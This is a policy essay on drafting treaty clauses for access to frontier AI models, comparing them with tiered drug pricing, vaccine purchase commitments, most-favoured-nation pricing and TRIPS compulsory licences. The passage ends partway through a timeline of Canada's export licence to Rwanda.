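# Lessons from medicine and vaccine access for treaty clauses on access to frontier AI

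## What an AI access clause has to settle

An access clause is a treaty provision that entitles a country to use artificial intelligence (AI) models developed in another country. Interest in such clauses comes from countries' unequal ability to build the most capable models, which takes energy, computing power, data, skilled people and capital. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) finds that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have all five. Most other countries can only buy or borrow, on terms that others set. Poorer countries have faced much the same problem with medicines and vaccines for decades, and treaty drafters can examine how the arrangements that governments, drug companies and the World Health Organization (WHO) tried there have worked.

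A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, a computation that uses thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it also needs chips. Inference capacity, the computing power available for inference, limits how many people can use a model at once and how heavily.

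The words "at a given time" are hard to draft around because the frontier moves quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the gap between the leading American models and the closest Chinese ones at about seven months. A promise of access to one named model would therefore lose much of its value within a year or so. Most treaty proposals set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and Stauffacher suggests 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ together with demonstrated capability. These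 thresholds identify models that need oversight, but they would work less well for defining what a supplier owes, because algorithms improve and a supplier could meet a fixed threshold with a model well behind its best.

People reach a frontier model in three ways. Most use an application, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, whose features, limits and price the developer sets. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model and get answers back, usually for a fee that rises with volume. A health ministry or a local company can therefore build its own service on a foreign model. Applications and APIs are both hosted access, meaning use over a network while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. The third way is to download the model's weights, which some developers publish. Anyone can then run, study and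 alter such an open-weight model. Chinese developers release several of their leading models in this form, Stauffacher notes, and two Swiss universities publish the weights, data and training method of a model called Apertus.

Downloading is the safer form of access for a country that fears being cut off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says open weights let communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI. But downloaded weights are of little use without computers to run them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) argues that open-source AI cannot deliver on its promise without public computing centres, and recommends centres explicitly mandated to serve developing countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a middle course, in which a US-led partnership of allied states would train a model and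 share it in one of two ways. Either users in every member state would call the model through a central API, or the partnership would transfer the model to a licensed entity in each state, which would then serve local users. The transfer would make members less dependent on computers abroad, but it would also create more copies to guard against theft.

### What the published drafts promise

Most draft AI treaties aim to restrain the technology and address access near the end, if at all. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Its only sentence on benefits, in Article VII, says that each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally. This obliges parties only to work on measures, and the benefits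 need not include access to models. A government could arguably comply by attending meetings, even if nobody in a poorer country ever received an account. The draft is more specific about withdrawing access. Article IV requires parties to test emergency plans, and it gives the withdrawal of API access as an example of how to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

Two texts from 2025 aim to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, until people can develop it safely. One is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and disclaim expertise in international law. Article XIII concerns tests that an international agency would run on AI models. It provides that "Parties will not gain access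 to AI models they did not train" unless the owner grants it, which keeps other governments from obtaining a developer's model through the testers. The article does not forbid sharing, but it gives other states no right to access if the owner refuses.

The other text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would leave current AI applications in use and mentions access to AI infrastructure as one benefit that might persuade states to join. Distribution generally gets little attention in this literature. Scholefield and colleagues excluded global inequality from their review of proposals made since 2023 because the proposals did not directly apply to it.

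Ho and colleagues come closest to designing a supplier. Their "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be an international partnership of governments and companies that contracts for access with leading developers, or pays them to develop suitable systems, and passes the results to groups that the market serves badly. They model it on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. They want such a body because private developers may neglect some languages and settings, set prices that exclude poorer users, or restrict their APIs so that rivals cannot imitate a model, a restriction that also blocks useful local applications.

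The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes and charge equitable prices for access. Ho and colleagues leave open how to calculate an equitable price, how much to buy, and in what order members would receive it. They also raise two larger doubts. Poor populations face obstacles to benefiting that are much more fundamental than a lack of access, so the scheme might be an ineffective way to promote development. And an organisation that spreads powerful general-purpose systems widely may also spread dangerous ones.

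Later texts give access more prominence but do not define it more exactly. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms, data and applications. It cites the technology-transfer provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as relevant experience, but specifies no amounts. Stauffacher argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless the same agreement provides access, and that the access must be "real, funded, and early". He proposes three routes, without giving figures for any of them: adapting open models to local needs, pooling computing power by region, and financing open models as public goods.

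Governments have been vaguer still. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026, but it only takes note of a voluntary charter on access to foundational AI resources (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more joined soon afterwards. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC, 2026) lists the accessibility of AI technologies and services among WAICO's priorities. Neither account mentions a price, a volume or a rule for dividing supply.

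None of these provisions specifies a price, a quantity or an allocation rule. This may be partly because their drafters have different things in mind. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits. A promise to share "benefits" can mean any of these, so a state that expected access to models could receive a training course instead.

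### Four questions for any access scheme

A clause that a recipient could enforce has to settle who pays what, how much the supplier reserves, who gets it first, and who can stop the supply. Any scheme for sharing a scarce product settles these points, if only by leaving them to the seller.

An access clause has to settle what recipients pay and who covers the rest. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) considers giving a technology away, subsidising it, or cross-subsidising it, so that some customers pay part of the cost of serving others. It also notes a call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for a global AI fund, which could shift some of the cost to donors. The paper adds that markets have already led to high uptake of some consumer versions of AI around the world. If so, a clause probably matters less for ordinary chatbots than for heavy API use and the newest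 models.

A clause that promises a quantity of AI access has to specify a unit, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the vaccine dose. The clause could promise a share of a developer's chips, of the hours those chips run, or of the requests they answer. These are different promises, because one long task can take as much capacity as many short questions. The clause also has to specify the period over which access is measured. A supplier could deliver a generous annual total and still have nothing to spare in the week of a cyberattack, when every government wants the same model.

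An access clause also has to settle who gets access first and who waits. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* outlines an order of priority for public computing centres, which would favour public-interest uses, publish their eligibility criteria and have independent reviewers check them. Priority can also apply to the date of release. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, under a US executive order the American government would preview the most advanced models before any "trusted partner" receives them. A country could therefore have a valid right to a model and still get it well after others.

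The developer, a treaty body, or the host state may hold the power to stop supply. The host state is the one whose law governs the producer and which can block its exports. The US government used that power against foreign users of two models in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

These answers depend on one another. A low price without a reserved quantity helps little in a shortage, because a supplier with too few chips earns more from customers who pay full price. A reserved quantity at full price may go unused. If the host state can suspend deliveries without consequences for itself, the recipient cannot rely on its access, even if that access is discounted.

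### Pills, vaccine doses and hosted AI

Whether an arrangement from medicine would work for AI depends on how closely AI access resembles a medical product. The table compares a pill, a vaccine dose and hosted AI access on five properties relevant to the four questions.

| Property | Pill | Vaccine dose | Hosted AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more unit | Usually very low once a factory is running | Low to moderate, with batch testing and often cold storage | Chip time and electricity for each request; small for a short question, much larger for a long task |
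| Whether one user's use reduces another's | Yes | Yes, though a vaccinated person may also protect others | The model does not run out; inference capacity does |
| Ease of resale | High: small, durable and easy to ship | Lower: doses spoil and usually need trained staff | Moderate: customers can share accounts or relay requests, but the supplier can look for this |
| Whether the supplier can revoke it after delivery | No | No | Yes, at any moment |
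| Risk of misuse | Mostly to the patient, with exceptions such as antibiotic resistance | Very low | Substantial, including harm to third parties in other countries |

Copying model weights costs almost nothing, but hosted access uses chip time for every answer. The cost of serving another country therefore depends on how busy the chips are, which can change by the hour. When chips are idle, a supplier can serve another country for little more than the price of electricity, much as a factory with spare capacity can make more pills cheaply. At full load, each extra request displaces someone else's, which puts the supplier in the position of a vaccine manufacturer during a pandemic. A clause written only for spare capacity would give no guidance when the chips are fully used.

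Sellers of cheap medicines worry about diversion, the resale or use of a low-priced product in a market where the price is higher. An AI supplier has some advantages in detecting this, since it can check accounts and payments and notice unusual traffic, whereas a drug company loses track of its pills once they leave the warehouse. But AI customers can also collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation, a problem drug companies don't have. Ho and colleagues warn that developers may find it hard to protect widely used models against this. A good imitation could displace a whole line of business, rather than the single sale lost to a smuggled pill.

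Medicine supply and hosted AI access differ most in what happens when access is revoked. A country that has received a shipment of pills can stockpile them and treat its patients whatever the producer or the host state does next. Hosted AI access cannot be stockpiled, because the provider has to serve each request as it is made. An AI clause would therefore have to secure continued access for as long as hospitals, banks or ministries rely on the service, whereas a medical supply contract has served its main purpose once the goods arrive.

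An AI access clause also has to weigh reliable access against the risk of misuse, a trade-off vaccine negotiators rarely faced. The abilities that make a model useful for software and chemistry also help attackers, and the harm can cross borders. A supplier of hosted access can refuse dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts, so it has a legitimate reason to keep the power to cut recipients off, even though they fear it. Open weights, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing without taking anything from other countries, and nobody can recall the copies, so an honest government and a criminal group are equally protected from losing access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit-sharing, alongside technology transfer and the redistribution of economic gains.

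Medicine offers four arrangements to test against these properties. Under tiered pricing, companies charge countries different prices for the same product, usually based on income. Licences let other firms make a patented product, either with the patent owner's permission (a voluntary licence) or with a government's permission and payment to the owner (a compulsory licence). During the COVID-19 pandemic, the purchasing scheme COVAX bought vaccines on behalf of many countries and divided them by an allocation rule. Reserved shares require manufacturers that sign contracts with WHO to set aside part of their pandemic output for it. The 2011 influenza framework uses reserved shares, and Article 12 of the 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement plans to, but that agreement was not yet in force in November 2026 because states were still negotiating its annex.

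## Tiered pricing of medicines and vaccines

No treaty obliges drug companies to set tiered prices. The TRIPS agreement requires most members of the World Trade Organization to grant 20-year patents on medicines, but it does not set prices by country income. A company that charges less in Malawi than in Germany does so because it expects to earn more that way, or because large buyers and campaigners have pressed it. An AI access clause built on tiered pricing would have to either suit the seller's interests or override them.

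### Why a seller charges poorer countries less

A drug company pays for research before it sells anything, and that cost is the same whether the drug reaches one country or a hundred. *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals* (Danzon and Towse, 2003) puts research at roughly 30 per cent of the total cost of developing, producing and marketing a new drug, counting what investors could have earned elsewhere during development. Making one more course of treatment usually costs very little, so any sale above that cost adds to profit, provided the low price does not lower prices elsewhere.

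Economists describe the best price for each market with the Ramsey rule:

(p − c)/p = k/e

Here p is the price, c is the cost of one more unit, and e is the market's price sensitivity, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The number k ranges from 0, where the price equals c and sales contribute nothing towards research, to 1, where the seller makes the largest profit it can.

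Suppose one more pack costs $1 to make and k is 1. In a rich market where e is 1.25, the mark-up is 80 per cent of the price, so the price is $5. In a poor market where e is 4, the mark-up is 25 per cent of the price, so the price is about $1.33. Charging $5 in both markets would earn the seller less. If e stays at 4 throughout, cutting the poor market's price from $5 to $1.33 multiplies sales there by almost 200 and profit there by about 16.

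Frank Ramsey published the underlying result in a 1927 paper on taxation. It gives the prices that raise a fixed sum with the least loss to buyers. For medicines, that sum is the cost of research, including a normal return for investors, and k should be just high enough to cover it. If k = 0.5 were enough, the prices in the example would fall to $1.67 and $1.14, and the poor market would still have the smaller mark-up.

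Danzon and Towse argue for tiered pricing on the grounds that a company seeking profit and a planner seeking to pay for research at the least cost to patients would choose the same pattern of prices, so governments would not need to regulate it. They expect competition between similar patented drugs to push profits down towards normal levels over time. They also cite a simulation by Dumoulin, in which separate national prices gave four to seven times as much access as a single world price.

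Danzon and Towse argue that a poor country that pays more than c reduces the amount that buyers in rich countries must pay for research. This is their reply to patients in rich countries, who often object that they are subsidising everyone else. In the example, each pack sold at $1.33 contributes 33 cents to research that buyers in the rich market would otherwise have to fund.

The argument depends on poorer buyers being more sensitive to price. This is plausible for people who pay for their own medicine but less so for people with insurance, who may hardly notice the price. *Value‐Based Differential Pricing* (Danzon, Towse and Mestre‐Ferrandiz, 2015) separates countries with universal insurance from those without it. In the insured countries, price sensitivity depends largely on how much the public payer is willing to spend for a given gain in health.

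### Three conditions, and how companies and governments enforce them

Tiered pricing works only if the seller has market power, can separate its markets, and can prevent diversion. Without market power, a rival would undercut any price above cost. Market power usually comes from patents, but it can also exist because a drug is difficult or unprofitable to make. For example, the American company Eli Lilly made two off-patent drugs for resistant tuberculosis that few other firms produced.

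To separate its markets, a seller has to sort buyers into groups and stop one group from buying at another's price. Companies do this with lists of countries. *A win-win solution* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) found that some firms used the World Bank's income groups, others used the United Nations list of least developed countries, and others offered their lowest prices to all of sub-Saharan Africa. Different packaging also helps separate markets. GSK supplied the same pneumonia vaccine in two-dose vials to the poorest countries and in one-dose vials to Latin America.

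A company can even charge different prices for the same drug depending on the disease it treats. In 2006, Gilead agreed to sell AmBisome for $20 a vial for treating visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection that kills mostly poor people, and it cut the price to $18 in 2009. Private buyers in Britain paid $153 in 2010. Patients in poor countries who needed AmBisome for fungal infections did not qualify for the discount.

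Preventing diversion depends partly on law. Traders can often legally resell a genuine product across borders, a practice called parallel trade, and TRIPS lets each country decide whether a patent owner may block such imports. The European Union allows parallel trade among its members. Danzon and Towse report that most of the savings usually go to the traders, while patients and insurers in the importing country keep paying the higher price.

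A 2003 EU regulation banned the re-import of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria drugs sold cheaply to 76 poor countries. Joining was voluntary, but to qualify, a company had to sell at 75 per cent below the average factory price in rich countries, or at production cost plus 15 per cent. The packs carried a logo, and the products were supposed to differ in colour, size or shape so that customs officers could recognise them.

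Manufacturers can also use confidential rebates to keep traders from buying stock at the discounted price. The distributor pays the ordinary price, and the manufacturer later pays the discount directly to the health ministry or agency that used the drug.

### HIV and hepatitis C medicines

Before generic competition began, prices for HIV medicines were only loosely related to national income. Danzon and Towse cite a study by Scherer and Watal of 15 HIV drugs in 18 countries from 1995 to 1999. Prices averaged 85 per cent of the American list price, and a fifth of them were above it. After generic manufacturers entered the market in 2001, buyers could compare a patent owner's discount with a competitor's offer.

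Moon and colleagues reviewed a decade of published prices for HIV drugs, malaria combination treatments, medicines for resistant tuberculosis, AmBisome and pneumococcal vaccines, and traced how prices changed when a competitor entered the market. Three of the four authors worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines. For HIV drugs, they drew on a review by Waning and colleagues of more than 7,000 purchases by developing countries between 2002 and 2007, which found that tiered prices for 15 of 18 drugs were 23 to 498 per cent higher than generic prices. In a separate set of published price lists, the generic was cheaper for 27 of 30 products.

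The price history of lopinavir/ritonavir, a drug combination for patients whose first treatment has failed, shows how a tiered price changes over time. Abbott Laboratories held the patents. The table gives the prices per patient per year that Moon and colleagues report.

| Year | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | African countries and 16 other least developed countries | $650 |
| 2002 | All African and least developed countries | $500 |
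| 2005 | MSF programmes in China | $5,000 |
| 2006 | Honduras | $7,775 |
| 2006 | 40 developing countries outside the lowest tier | $2,200 |
| 2007 | Developing countries outside the lowest tier | $1,000 |
| 2009 | African and least developed countries, after a generic appeared at $470 | $440 |

Abbott held its lowest price at $500 for seven years. In August 2009 the Clinton HIV/AIDS Initiative announced a generic at $470, and within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440. Danzon and Towse had predicted that a company confident of keeping its markets separate would charge poor countries about what a generic maker would. That was roughly true of Abbott's lowest tier, since no generic was cheaper before 2009. But Abbott seems to have had little reason to lower its price until a rival undercut it. Moon and colleagues raise the possibility that a tiered price can be low enough to keep competitors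 out, which helps patients at first but may harm them later. Abbott supplied at least 80 per cent of the developing-country market for this drug from 2006 to 2008, while generics supplied at least 80 per cent of the market for other HIV medicines.

Novartis's malaria drug Coartem followed a similar course. The company offered it to developing countries in 2001 at $2.40 per adult treatment, which it described as the cost of production, and kept that price for five years. Novartis cut the price to $1.80 when a generic version qualified for donor funding, and to $1.50 soon after a substitute became available at $1.00. Production may have become cheaper, but outsiders had no way to check. A treaty that promised access to frontier AI "at cost" would therefore need an auditor to verify the cost.

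For hepatitis C the discounts were much larger. Gilead's sofosbuvir, which American regulators approved in 2013, cost $84,000 per course of treatment in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, generic companies could sell it at a profit for $150 to $300. Even with a discount of almost 99 per cent, the poorer buyers were paying at least three times that price. The size of a discount from the rich-country price is therefore a weak guide to whether a poor country can afford a product.

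Moon and colleagues also found cases where tiered pricing did better than competition. In 2001, Eli Lilly supplied its two tuberculosis drugs through a WHO programme at $1.02 a vial for capreomycin and $0.14 a capsule for cycloserine. It passed the manufacturing technology to several generic firms and then withdrew. By 2011 the programme was paying $4.00 for capreomycin, with a replacement supplier quoting $8.00, and at least $0.59 for cycloserine. The programme had approved fewer than 50,000 treatments between 2000 and 2008, too few to support several factories. AmBisome's only generic competitor was also more expensive, at $25 a vial.

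Moon and colleagues conclude that competition should be the default where the market is large and several firms can produce, and that tiered pricing is a useful stopgap where the market is small or production capacity is scarce. The price evidence supports this, though case studies cannot show what would have happened to the same drug under the other system. Moon and colleagues also accept that competition would work in the long run only if research were funded another way, such as through prizes or public grants.

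### Vaccines for the poorest countries

Vaccines are harder to copy than pills, and a few large buyers dominate purchasing for poor countries. Gavi pays for vaccines in countries below an income threshold, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys them. Tiered prices in this market come from negotiated contracts, some of which also commit the seller to supplying set quantities.

The most ambitious contract covered vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. In 2007 WHO attributed more than 700,000 deaths a year among young children in developing countries to it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine from any firm that met set standards and accepted a capped price. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how the commitment worked.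 They helped to design it, so they know it well but are hardly neutral.

Firms competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Planners estimated the annual need at 200 million doses, and a firm that promised a share of that amount each year earned the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent, which entitled each to $225 million. Donors paid the money as a top-up of $3.50 a dose on early purchases, so the companies received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply and no more than $3.50 afterwards.

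The contracts tied the subsidy to promised capacity, so a firm had to commit to more doses each year to get more of the fund. Under a plain subsidy per dose, a single manufacturer with a small factory could have collected the whole fund slowly, and a bigger factory would only have brought the money in sooner. The contracts are a rare case in which poorer buyers obtained both a low price and a committed quantity.

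The results were good for supply but weaker on price. By 2016, annual deliveries exceeded 160 million doses, and 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compare it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace.

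That comparison cannot isolate the commitment's effect, because the two vaccines differ in other ways. The final evaluation that Gavi published concluded that the scheme raised supply and probably coverage, but that demand might well have been high without it. It found no evidence that the scheme sped up research, and reported serious shortages in the first three or four years. It also judged the scheme "relatively ineffective at driving price competition", largely because a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, entered the market so late.

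UNICEF's price list *Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine* (2024) shows that the Serum Institute's base price for Gavi countries was $2.00 a dose from 2020 and $1.50 from 2023. In 2024, Pfizer was still charging $2.75 a dose in four-dose vials, and GSK was charging $2.90.

Critics thought the donors had overpaid. Moon and colleagues cite an estimate that a dose cost $1 to $3 to produce, and MSF Access Campaign (2020) objected that most of the subsidy went to two companies whose vaccines were close to market when the scheme began. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the two would probably have accepted less, but defend the higher price as insurance against the firms refusing. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower offer carried even a 4 per cent risk of refusal, which would have left children without the vaccine. That percentage depends on what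 else the donors could have bought with the savings.

### Middle-income countries

Tiering has served the poorest countries far better than those with slightly higher incomes. Honduras paid $7,775 for lopinavir/ritonavir in 2006, about six times Brazil's price, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's and the two countries had similar rates of HIV. Brazil had a larger market and could credibly threaten to license a local producer. Abbott cut its price for countries excluded from its lowest tier from $2,200 to $1,000 after Thailand licensed the drug without its consent in January 2007. In these cases, bargaining power affected prices more than income did.

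Some country lists also matched need poorly. Bristol-Myers Squibb put southern Africa, which has the world's highest HIV rates, in a more expensive tier than other African countries and charged $547 a year there for its HIV drug atazanavir, compared with $412 in the cheaper tier. Cancer drugs often had little or no tiered pricing. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports little variation in the prices of widely used cancer drugs across Southeast Asia in 2011, although incomes per person differed threefold or more.

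Vaccine prices show the same gap. WHO's *MI4A Vaccine Purchase Database* collects the prices countries report paying. The table gives the lowest and highest prices per dose in 2024 for three groups: countries that Gavi supports, upper-middle-income countries that buy for themselves, and high-income countries that buy for themselves.

| Vaccine | Gavi countries, through UNICEF | Upper-middle-income, buying alone | High-income, buying alone |
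|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal, 10 strains | $1.50–2.90 | $5.96–59.32 | $25.32–41.11 |
| Pneumococcal, 13 strains | $2.75–3.30 | $3.81–48.60 | $17.14–56.81 |
| Human papillomavirus, 4 strains | $4.50 | $5.20–103.57 | $40.00 |
| Rotavirus, single-strain | $0.60–2.28 | $2.56–17.32 | $10.26–72.21 |

Some of the spread in prices reflects different brands and vial sizes, and not every country reports what it pays. Even so, at least one upper-middle-income country paid more for the ten-strain pneumococcal vaccine than any high-income country in the data.

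Average income also hides inequality. Where a small wealthy group buys most of the medicine, a company may earn more by pricing for that group than for the majority. Danzon and Towse propose a separate, cheaper supply for the poor within each country. Governments often try this by discounting medicines in public clinics, but Moon and colleagues note that private sellers accounted for more than 70 per cent of the tuberculosis drug market in India and the Philippines. A discount confined to public clinics would miss many poor patients there.

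Latin American governments tried to avoid middle-tier prices by buying together. The Pan American Health Organization's joint purchasing fund required suppliers to give it their lowest price anywhere. GSK offered its pneumococcal vaccine to Gavi countries at $7 and then $3.50, but it risked losing the sale to the organization rather than extend the poorest countries' price to a whole region of richer ones. The organization at first declined to buy, then later accepted a price of $14.85.

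### When wealthy states peg their prices to those abroad

The Latin American clause is a form of reference pricing, in which a buyer bases what it will pay on prices elsewhere. Many rich countries do this. Reference pricing does not require goods to cross a border, so a ban on parallel trade gives no protection against it.

In the Ramsey example, suppose rich buyers insist on paying the same price as poor buyers. Danzon and Towse show that the seller's best single price then depends on the average price sensitivity of the two markets, weighted by their sales. If the rich market makes up nine-tenths of sales, the average is 1.525 and the best single price is about $2.90. Rich buyers save $2.10 a pack, while poor buyers pay more than twice the earlier $1.33 and buy less than a twentieth as much. If the poor country could pay no more than $1.33, the seller would earn more by not supplying it.

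There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Maini and Pammolli used a model of European drug launches to estimate that reference pricing delays entry into eight lower-income European countries by up to a year per drug, according to a University of Akron blog post. Since 1991, a similar rule has required manufacturers to give Medicaid, the American programme that covers people on low incomes, the best discount they give any private customer. According to Danzon and Towse, companies responded by offering private customers smaller discounts.

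Their preferred remedy is to keep rebates confidential, so that other governments cannot see them and demand the same. They oppose a published schedule of discounts, which MSF favoured, partly because no single percentage suits every drug and partly because suppliers may stop competing to go below a published price. Companies could also refuse to take part.

Secrecy also prevents small countries from knowing whether they have struck a good bargain, and it keeps the public from judging how well officials negotiated. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria requires recipients to disclose what they pay. Danzon and Towse suggest independent audits as a substitute for disclosure, and WHO's database publishes prices without naming the countries. Treaty drafters would also have to choose between secrecy and disclosure, because a price written into the text would be visible to every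 government that might want the same one.

### The US most-favoured-nation policy

The United States, the largest source of drug company profits, has now adopted reference pricing too. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order seeking "most-favoured-nation" prices, so that Americans would pay no more than people in comparable rich countries. The first scheme, for Medicaid, began in January 2026. *Cost-effectiveness thresholds used in the United States vs most favored nations* lists the scheme's eight reference countries as Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Japan, Denmark and Switzerland.

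Two further schemes would cover Medicare, the programme mainly for older Americans, and make manufacturers pay rebates when American prices exceed international benchmarks. Officials proposed them in December 2025 and sent final versions for White House review in June 2026. Vogel, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare spending and most-favored-nation pricing models*, question how much the schemes would cover. By September 2026 the administration had announced voluntary agreements with 26 manufacturers, at least ten of which had disclosed or confirmed exemptions from Medicare pricing schemes. Drugs sold by companies with agreements made up 92 per cent of the eligible spending in one scheme and 74 per cent in the other.

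*Taking stock of most-favored nation deals* (Kirson, Dooley and colleagues, 2026) studied the share prices of 16 companies and found that investors reacted most strongly, and largely positively, to the first deal, Pfizer's. This is consistent with the deals having a limited effect on American revenue, but investors may also have been relieved that the terms were not worse.

A company can close the gap between its American and foreign prices by cutting the American price, raising the foreign ones, or staying out of the reference countries. Most early evidence concerns staying out. Insmed won European approval for its lung drug Brinsupri in November 2025 but held back the launch because of the policy, according to BioSpace's *Trump’s MFN Pricing Expected To Delay More European Drug Launches*. *Potential impact of the MFN model on innovative medicine*, by the consultancy CRA, cites a Reuters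 finding that EU drug launches fell by 35 per cent in the ten months after the order.

It is uncertain how much of that fall the policy caused. Alciati and Macaulay's *MFN Shockwaves Beyond the US* followed medicines that won European authorisation between November 2024 and April 2026, and found faster launches in Germany but also selective decisions not to launch. Povsic and Avissar's *Most Favored Nation (MFN) in Motion* reports signs of fewer or later European launches but considers it difficult to show that the policy caused them. An industry survey, covered by EconoTimes in *Biopharma Survey Flags EU5 Launch Risks Under U.S. MFN Policy*, recorded worries and changes of plan but no confirmed cancellations.

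None of the eight reference countries is poor, so the policy does not directly threaten Gavi's prices or the lowest price tier for HIV drugs. But it weakens the remedy that Danzon and Towse proposed, which relies on keeping discounts secret, because manufacturers will have to disclose their net prices, after rebates, according to CRA. A government with enough buying power can demand to see those discounts, and a later administration could add poorer countries to the list.

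Fattorini (2026), in *MFN sparks defiance from Europe’s larger nations, uncertainty among smaller ones*, reports that European governments are considering unified drug prices to resist American pressure to spend more. Unified prices would narrow price differences further. They might strengthen Europe's bargaining position with the companies, but poorer countries could lose the lower prices they now negotiate for themselves.

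## Compulsory and voluntary licences

Tiered pricing leaves one seller in control of supply, whereas a compulsory or voluntary licence lets another firm make the product. The TRIPS rules on compulsory licences, and the later decisions that relax them, lower medicine prices by letting a rival producer in or making the threat of one credible, rather than by setting prices.

### What TRIPS requires and permits

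Article 27 of TRIPS requires members of the World Trade Organization to make patents available in all fields of technology. Article 28 lets the owner stop others from making, selling or importing the product during the patent's term, which under Article 33 lasts 20 years from the filing date. In return, Article 29 requires the applicant to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. A generic firm can therefore study a new drug years before it may sell a copy.

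Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement lets a government authorise someone other than the owner to use a patent. The would-be producer must first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and can turn to the government only if that fails within a reasonable time. Governments may waive this requirement in an emergency, or when they want the product for public, non-commercial use. The licence cannot be exclusive, a court or other independent authority must be able to review it, and the owner must receive "adequate remuneration", for which the article gives no formula. Article 31 does not require a health emergency for a compulsory licence, though many people believe it does.

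Article 31(f) of the TRIPS Agreement caused the most trouble for poor countries. It requires a licensee to produce mainly for the market of the country that grants the licence. Brazil or India could license a local factory, but a country without drug factories needed a supplier abroad, and the supplier's government could not license production mainly for export.

In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001). They affirmed that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health and that each government may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences. The declaration made governments' existing powers safer to use without creating new ones. South Centre (2021), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reviewed the next twenty years and judged that the declaration had helped governments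 use the flexibilities in TRIPS.

Ministers left the export problem to later talks. WTO members waived the limit in August 2003, subject to conditions, and agreed in December 2005 to make the waiver permanent as Article 31bis, which took effect in January 2017.

### The export route and its one completed use

Article 31bis usually requires two governments to act on each order. The importing country notifies the WTO of the product and quantity it needs and confirms that it cannot make enough itself. The rules presume this for the least developed countries. If the drug is patented in the importing country, that country must also license the import. The exporting country then licenses production of only the quantity needed, and the manufacturer must ship all of it to the importer. To limit diversion, the manufacturer must mark the product and publish the quantities online before shipping. The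 patent owner receives one payment, in the exporting country, based on the value of the drug to the importer.

Only one order has gone through the whole process. Apotex, a Canadian generic company, combined three HIV drugs in a single tablet called Apo-TriAvir and sold it to Rwanda. The dates and quantities below come mainly from a 2010 Canadian statement to the WTO, published by the campaign group KEI, and from *Delivery past due* (Elliott 2008), an account by a lawyer at the Canadian HIV/AIDS Legal Network.

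| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2004 | Canada's parliament passes an export law, in force a year later |
| December 2005 | Apotex submits the tablet to Canada's health regulator |
| Mid-2006 | The regulator and WHO approve it, but no country has asked for it |
| 13 July 2007 | Apotex asks three patent owners for voluntary licences |
| 19 July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it intends to import 15.6 million tablets |
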